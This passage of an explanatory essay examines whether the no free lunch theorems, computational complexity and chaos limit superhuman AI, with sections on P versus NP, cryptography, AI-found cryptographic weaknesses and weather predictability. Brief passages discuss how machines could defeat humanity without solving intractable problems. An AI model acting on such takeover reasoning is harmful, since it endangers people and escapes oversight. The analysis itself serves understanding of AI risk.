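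The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended Kelly's argument in a 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorems cover all possibilities regardless of how likely each one is. He relies instead on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", that adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it for others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other in every environment. Such an organism would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas, and Hoel argues that it could not exist, even though it is easy to define. In a later note he granted that single AI systems had become good at many tasks. He now expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

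The newest version comes from AI researchers who want to build superhuman systems. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorems against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. They conclude that AI should specialize, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example. Yet they propose, as a goal, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot.

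Kelly and Hoel doubt superhuman AI on the same premise that leads Goldfeder and colleagues to recommend it. They differ over how capable people are. Kelly suggests that humans may be near the maximum, while Goldfeder and colleagues think that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is objectively bad at chess, because an ordinary computer can play far better. If evolution fitted the human mind to a narrow range of tasks, there is probably a lot of room to outperform people at other tasks, including much of science and engineering, which is a reason to expect machines to overtake them.

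Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains and large AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with real amounts of time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is also true of a system that can handle far more problems than people can.

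### The real world is not a random draw

In the blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the no free lunch theorem trivial. It amounts to saying that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He thought that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticism in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to a proof of impossibility.

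Yudkowsky spells out the objection with a coin that may be biased. A simple method of prediction, Laplace's rule of succession, starts from the assumption that every degree of bias is equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives this probability of heads on the next flip:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A learner that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, as the theorem does, still gives even odds after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads followed by tails is as likely as a thousand heads followed by another. Laplace's rule does slightly worse than this learner if the coin is fair, but soon does much better if the coin is biased either way.

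MIRI's reply goes on to rank methods of prediction by how many kinds of pattern they can pick up:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred flips, and can do the same for any other bias.
- A person also notices when heads, tails, tails keeps repeating. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.
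- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that nobody can compute, finds any pattern that a sufficiently short program could produce.

On this account, generality is a matter of degree, measured across worlds with patterns like ours. Humans are more general than octopuses, which is why humans have walked on the Moon. Their reasoning worked there because the Moon obeys the same physics as the Earth. Yudkowsky agrees that human reasoning would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

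Yudkowsky also answers the example of the octopus's body. A person at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, as people learn to fly planes. Even if an AI needed three days to learn the same thing, the delay would not matter much. The theorem implies that learning takes some experience, but Chollet's conclusion requires that it take a great deal. Yudkowsky calls this kind of step "bounded, therefore harmless" and compares it to concluding that a supernova is harmless because it is not infinitely hot.

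His most damaging question is why an argument against superhuman AI does not also show that humans cannot greatly outperform chimpanzees. An argument from the no free lunch theorem fails this test. Averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than a chimpanzee or random guessing. Yet people build rockets and chimpanzees do not, so two agents can have the same average and still differ enormously in capability. The theorem therefore cannot show that the difference between a machine and a person would be small.

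Chollet himself later treated general intelligence as real. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described it as the ability to deal with novelty and uncertainty, and said the AI of the time had very little of it. But an agent can have more or less of this ability, and no theorem limits it to the human level.

### Giving simple worlds more weight

The eight functions show how an assumption about the world can make one learner better than another. Suppose that 000 and 111, the two simplest, are each four times as likely as any of the others, so the total weight is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. The learner that predicts C will equal B is right for functions with a combined weight of 10, or 71% of the time. The contrary learner is right 29% of the time. When all eight functions were equally likely, both were right 50% of the time.

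The general version measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as the Legg–Hutter score does. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. At most about one in a million sequences of bits has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the sequence. An average over all possible data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

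Real data are different, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* by compressing them with trained neural networks. To test whether one kind of learner could exploit the patterns in very different fields, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and trained networks designed for image recognition on them. The images lacked the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still predicted well. The team also measured the probabilities that the language model GPT-3 assigned to various number sequences, and found that they fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random settings, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

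The history of the field supports the same conclusion. Researchers used to build separate systems for images, language and tables, but can now use one type of network, the transformer, for all three. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a learner. Their results also weaken the argument from finite energy, which assumes that each task requires its own share of energy. When tasks share patterns, what a system learns for one can help it with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but point out that training on tasks with conflicting demands can make a system worse at each of them.

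### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Hoel's principle does not depend on an average over all possible worlds, so it needs a separate answer, much of which comes from a reader's comment under his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective. There may be a boundary at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but an agent far below it can improve at everything at once. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so at least one such improvement has already happened, and the principle does not show that humans have reached the boundary.

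A mind also does not have to be best at everything to be superior to people. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes separate skills such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. Likewise, one mind can exceed another in every dimension of intelligence, however many there are. A mind with uneven abilities may also be formidable. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the most capable systems will probably fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and such failures do not show that they lack outstanding general intelligence.

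In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura argues that many trade-offs in human brains come from biology. A larger brain uses more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they begin to fire at random. Signals between distant parts of the brain are slow. Evolution also selected for reproduction in small social groups, where being likeable could help more than reasoning well. Engineers building a computer also face limits on energy and heat, but they can supply far more power than a body can, and the computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal.

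Kaura also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental task usually do well on others. If every gain in one ability required a loss in another, the opposite pattern would be more likely. This is evidence that most people are below the boundary, though it does not show how far below. A machine could also avoid some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking to suit the task, which people can do only to a limited extent.

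Hoel's strongest remaining point is that specialists would outcompete any generalist. They may well do so at their own specialities, but a generalist can use them, as a general AI could run a chess program if it needed to play chess. Kaura expects that specialized systems will no longer protect people from a general AI once it uses those systems better than people do. *There are no free lunches* concedes that machines must eventually face trade-offs and that nobody knows at what point.

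### Every learner needs assumptions

Wolpert describes the uniform average over problems as a tool for comparing methods, and he never claimed that all problems are equally likely. The average shows that a method's performance depends on how well the method matches the problems it is used on. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that anyone who calls a learner general is assuming some structured range of tasks, whether or not they state it.

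This dependence remains even though the real world is not random. Wolpert shows that all methods also perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems. A preference for simple explanations is therefore an assumption about the world, and it is consistent with the theorems. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are good evidence that this preference suits real data, but relying on them for future data also means assuming that the future will resemble the past. David Hume raised this problem about all reasoning from experience in the 18th century, and a superintelligence could not solve it by thinking harder.

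People rely on the same assumption, so an AI would be at a disadvantage only where its other assumptions fit the world worse than people's do, for example in a situation unlike anything in its training. We would need experiments to find out how often that happens.

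## Problems that would take too long to compute

An agent may know a method that is certain to solve a problem but not have enough time to finish it. For many problems, every known method that always finds the best answer would take longer than the age of the universe on large instances. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Some writers have used this theory to argue that an AI could never do much better than people.

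### How cost grows

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. For $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible routes, since the starting point and the direction make no difference. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about two years. For 30 cities it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

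In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method than checking every tour. It takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which a modern computer can do in less than a second. But each added city slightly more than doubles the number of steps, so this method also becomes too slow when there are enough cities.

The table shows how much extra computing helps somebody who can now handle a problem with 100 items.

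| Cost for $n$ items grows like | With 1,000 times more computing | With a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 100,000 items | 100 million items |
| $n^2$ | about 3,200 items | 100,000 items |
| $n^3$ | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
| $2^n$ | about 110 items | about 120 items |

When each added item doubles the computation a problem requires, a thousand times more computation is enough for about ten more items. Theorists call this growth exponential. If a problem has $n$ items, growth like $n$, $n^2$ or any other fixed power of $n$ is polynomial, and theorists usually count a problem as easy if the computation it requires grows this way.

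### P, NP and NP-hard

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. She can check a proposed group by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

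Every problem in P is also in NP. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P equals NP, then whenever a solution is quick to check, there is also a fairly quick way to find one. Most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP. The best-known example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables meets a list of conditions. Many other problems can be translated into SAT, such as whether three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries on a map different colours. A programmer can create the variables "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue", and do the same for every other country. For each country, one condition is that at least one of its three variables is true.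 Another condition is that France and Spain are not both red, and there is a similar condition for every colour and every border. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT. The travelling salesman problem, Fortnow's problem about groups of friends and tens of thousands of others are also NP-hard. If any NP-hard problem within NP has a fast method, they all do.

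### The argument from complexity

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue that an AI could not quickly make itself far more intelligent, in essays that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. His main example was chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take computing time that grows like $N^2$. If designing minds is similar, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, since twice the effort would reach about 1.4 times the team's level, which is 70% of the AI's.

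In a follow-up, Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet in which an agent of intelligence 1 builds one of intelligence 2, which builds the next. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and that each generation has the same time and hardware. On the simplest reading of the model, generation $k+1$ then has the intelligence

$$I_{k+1} = 2\sqrt{I_k}$$

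This gives 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and so on, approaching 4 but never passing it. Naam concluded that there would be no runaway growth, but a mind four times as intelligent as the whole team that started the process might well be a superintelligence. Gwern makes the same point more generally, arguing that a rise in intelligence matters if it stops above the human level. He adds that an AI would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, because it could copy itself.

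Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them will never run out of work. He named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes at the time. Gwern replies that these games are hard in the same sense, yet machines surpassed people at both. AI has since solved many famous open problems in mathematics.

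Neither Naam nor Myhrvold set out every premise, so Gwern rebuilt the argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
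6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, all AIs together have a small effect.
8. So AI will have only small long-term effects.

Gwern grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five steps doubtful or false.

### Typical cases and good enough answers

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P does not equal NP, any fast method must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check software and prove theorems. In a 2012 paper that Gwern quotes, Jussi Rintanen described a program that turns planning problems into SAT problems. One problem about satellites became a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The number of ways to assign values to those variables has about six million digits, yet the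 program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the problem into SAT.

The travelling salesman problem is also far easier in practice than the number of possible tours suggests. Researchers have found a tour of 85,900 cities and proved that no shorter one exists. By 2007, they had also found a route for a "world tour" of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a journey of 1,000 km, that would add less than half a kilometre. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company has little reason to do so.

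An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. The theorems about navigation in arbitrary buildings still hold.

Step 1 therefore fails as stated. Many important problems are NP-hard in general, but the instances people need to solve are often manageable, especially when a nearly optimal answer is enough.

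### What became of protein folding

Naam also mentioned protein folding and described some versions of it as exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Even in simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard.

In a 2020 blind test of protein shape prediction, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as laboratory experiments for most of the proteins. It has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

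AlphaFold learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and from comparisons between related proteins, so it does not have to search through every possible shape. The hardness proof still holds, but it concerns worst cases, and the proteins in living things are unlikely to be worst cases. Many fold within seconds, and evolution tends to remove those that don't fold reliably. AlphaFold does less well on proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts the final shape rather than the process of folding. Exact simulation of large molecules remains as hard as Naam thought, but biologists can predict most protein shapes without it.

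### Speed, hardware and small advantages

Complexity classes describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, not how fast any particular machine runs. Two agents can face the same growth and still differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better code or chips designed for the task. In Gwern's parable about two worms, one character points out that a theorem about mazes is not a comparison of maze-solvers.

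Gwern also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing, when a capable agent could obtain more. This objection is weaker because it depends on how quickly computing time grows with the size of the problem. The table above shows that a million times more computing helps a great deal if the time grows like $n^2$, but allows only 20 more items if the time doubles with each one. For problems where the time grows exponentially and no good approximation exists, steps 2 and 3 of the argument hold.

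Steps 4 and 5 are the weakest, because small advantages can decide a contest and then accumulate. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each additional neuron seems to add less than the one before, humans have transformed the planet far more than cats have.

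Not every advantage compounds like this. A company gains almost nothing from a cleverer planner if its delivery routes are already within 0.05% of the best possible. But step 5 has to hold for nearly every task, and it doesn't hold for war, business or research, where an early lead often helps to create the next one. Step 7 is also weak, because software is easy to copy. Millions of AIs that were no better than people at any hard problem could still change the world through their numbers alone.

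### Problems that are hard in practice too

Complexity theorists reasonably object that these success stories are a selected sample. Companies use SAT solvers on problems where they work, and people rarely publicize the problems where they fail.

A solver that handles some formulas with millions of variables can fail on others with only a few hundred. One such formula encodes the question of whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, on problems of this kind, the type of reasoning most solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. But a child who can count can answer immediately, because counting removes the difficulty. Finding better approaches like this is one of the things a more intelligent agent should be good at.

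Even approximate solutions can take too long to compute. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the proof makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does. Max-Cut is one of them, so no fast method can give a better guarantee than the 1990s one unless P equals NP. Again unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee finding a group of mutual friends even 1% as large as the largest one in a network. These are worst-case results, and a program may do much better on real networks.

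The best evidence that hard cases are common comes from cryptography. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. In one, Heuristica, hard cases exist but are so rare that nobody can find any. In another, Cryptomania, people can produce hard problems whenever they like, together with answers they keep secret. Internet security depends on our living in something like Cryptomania, and decades of failed attacks suggest that we do.

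Computational hardness is sometimes a practical limit. Iris van Rooij and colleagues even argue from a proof of intractability that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning. But a problem that is hard for every agent gives people no advantage over a machine. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, as long as they were smarter than people and had better rules of thumb than evolution gave us. Hardness protects people only where a machine would have to solve a problem it cannot solve to harm them.

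### Where hardness does protect

The one-time pad is a cipher that defeats any intelligence. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the result is 1101. An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 can try all 16 possible keys, but they produce all 16 possible messages, once each. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the intercepted text leaves the eavesdropper exactly as uncertain as before:

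$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{intercepted text}) = P(\text{message})$$

More computing power cannot overcome this limit. But the two parties must exchange in advance a key that is as long as everything they will ever want to send, keep it secret and never reuse it. Soviet agencies reused some of their keys in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read part of their traffic.

Almost all other cryptography uses short keys, so an attacker with enough time could try them all. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need almost 800 times the age of the universe to try them all. Each added bit doubles the attacker's search but adds almost no work for the defender.

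However, there may be a shortcut to breaking encryption. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and nobody has proved that this is difficult. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, but P could differ from NP even if factoring were easy. Without a proof, cryptographers trust a system if experts have tried for years to break it and failed.

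An AI has already shown that this kind of trust can be misplaced. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key would cut the attacker's work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, or about 2 × 10^19. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No one had deployed it yet, so the attack put no users at risk.

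In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described these as flaws in the underlying mathematics that had always existed, and did not publish the details. They do not consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public, and the NSA (the US codebreaking agency) and two other agencies had reached a similar assessment three days earlier. VandeHei (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

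The newly found weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. However, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published research slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of these standards. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the approach. NIST (2026), the agency that issues the standards, remains confident in them.

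Defenders can therefore move to stronger systems, and AI can help them find weaknesses early. But replacing cryptography takes years, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. An attacker may also be able to read messages without breaking the encryption. Gwern describes how, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware bugs, tapped private cables and stole keys. Even a one-time pad gives no protection against someone who copies the key or persuades its owner to hand it over.

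### What AI proved about hardness in late 2026

AI systems have also produced results showing that some problems are computationally easier than theorists thought, and that others are harder.

Linear programming means finding the best plan when costs and constraints are simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make from limited supplies. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner. It is usually fast, but theorists have built examples on which common versions take exponentially many steps. Other methods take polynomial time even in the worst case, but their number of arithmetic steps also depends on how many digits the input numbers have.

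On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that removes this dependence, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The company also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. Because the conjecture is false, no version of the simplex method that walks along edges can be fast in every case. Businesses can still use the method because their problems were never the worst cases.

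The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each condition, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Many other hardness results relied on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. If the exponent were $\sqrt{n}$, for instance, 10,000 variables would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$. The actual exponent is different, but the hypothesis ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

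The refutation has no practical use so far. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and conditions. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms, so no computer could ever store an input large enough to benefit. The hypothesis was false, but real formulas are no easier to solve than before. Inferring real-world capability from complexity classes can therefore also fail when a problem turns out to be easier in theory than expected.

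Other results established new limits. The determinant of a table of numbers is calculated by adding some products of its entries and subtracting others. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, it is $ad - bc$. The permanent adds all the same products, giving $ad + bc$. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but nobody has found a fast way to calculate large permanents. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial as the table grows. This settles the VP versus VNP question, which theorists had long considered a warm-up for P versus NP.

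OpenAI also proved an exact limit for multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, an operation that accounts for much of the computation in neural networks. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps, and the lowest exponent any agent can achieve is 9/4. For $n$ = 10,000, that means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which may be large enough to make the best method useless in practice.

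### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and experts disagreed about how long it would remain so. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". A day earlier, he had put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and the result on the permanent had then raised it by a point.

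Fortnow also believes that P differs from NP, but on Computational Complexity he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians eventually ruled out every packing of spheres denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The reader's argument is stronger, since 2026 brought many results that experts had not expected to live to see.

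Learning whether P equals NP might change less in practice than the problem's fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while solvers still work well on the problems people care about. Similarly, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography is breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that RSA or any other specific cipher is safe.

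## Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast, however fast the agent can compute. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts investigated what this means for superintelligence. They concluded that no agent could predict certain things, including some human behaviour, and that people may therefore be harder to manipulate than many assume.

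### How errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a system with a small error $\epsilon$, and errors grow at a constant rate $\lambda$. After a time $t$ the error is

$$\text{error}(t) = \epsilon \, e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast is useful until the error reaches $\delta$, the most the forecaster will tolerate. This happens at the time $T$ for which $\delta = \epsilon \, e^{\lambda T}$. Dividing both sides by $\epsilon$, taking the natural logarithm and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the horizon:

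$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

This is the formula Ganguly used, without his constant $C$. The growth rate $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If it is 0.69 per day, errors double every day.

Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large gains in precision extend a forecast modestly. If errors double daily and the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times the starting one, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, measuring a thousand times more precisely would make the forecast last a thousand times as long.

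Better instruments can reduce the starting error, but Heninger and Johnson list other sources of error. Computers round numbers, theories may fail in untested conditions, and outside forces disturb the system. A more intelligent agent could reduce many of these errors, but not those caused by heat and quantum effects at very small scales.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through a simplified pinball machine with three round disks in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, $L$, are 5 cm wide. To see how errors grow, he compares two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart:

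1. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. Since the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. The difference is at least $d/R$, measured in radians.
2. A ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so any difference in the direction of the surface counts twice. The two paths now diverge by an angle of at least $2d/R$.
3. The balls travel at least a distance $L$ to the next disk. By then they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart, which is $5d$ with these measurements.

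The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. At fivefold per bounce, it grows about 244 million times in 12 bounces, so an initial error the width of an atom, 10^-10 m, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other may miss it. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
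|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 10^-10 m (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 10^-17 m | 21.9 |

Heninger says that nobody could do better than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This limit is too strict, because the principle limits heavy objects less than light ones. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow a precision of roughly 10^-17 m. But his conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, since ten million times more precision extends the forecast only from about 12 bounces to about 22.

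### Why weather forecasts run out

The usual estimate is that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a stricter limit than the horizon formula implies. The formula implies that a forecaster can always gain more time by measuring better, but in the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes 7 days to spread from large storms to the whole globe, 3.5 days to reach that size from the next size down, 1.75 days for the step before that, and so on. These times never add up to more than 14 days, however small the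 initial error. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this kind of limit.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested for such a limit with ICON, a weather model based on the laws of physics. They ran sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting points, reducing the differences in steps from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. Until the differences were about a tenth of today's errors, each reduction extended the forecast horizon by the same amount. Further reductions helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The figure depends on how much error the user accepts. Other experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite found limits of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

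Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now forecast at least as well as the best physics-based models and run up to 100,000 times faster. When Selz and Craig gave several AI models smaller and smaller starting errors, the forecasts of one group kept reaching further ahead at the same rate, as if the atmosphere were predictable without limit. The other models did show a limit, but it came from numerical noise in the computation. For two of them, the noise disappeared on a different type of processor.

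Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain why. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, where errors grow most quickly, so the networks learn the average effect of these motions but not how they amplify errors. The team compared versions of one AI model, Pangu-Weather, that advance the forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with 1-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, with small errors growing quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Ignoring unpredictable detail can therefore improve a forecast of the larger pattern.

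Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the prediction is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models and found that they also do poorly at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. An AI model's results are therefore poor evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted without limit.

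The strongest challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim. Using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, they compared forecasts for 2020 with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions to minimize the error. Across 732 start times, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim think this shows that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for about a month.

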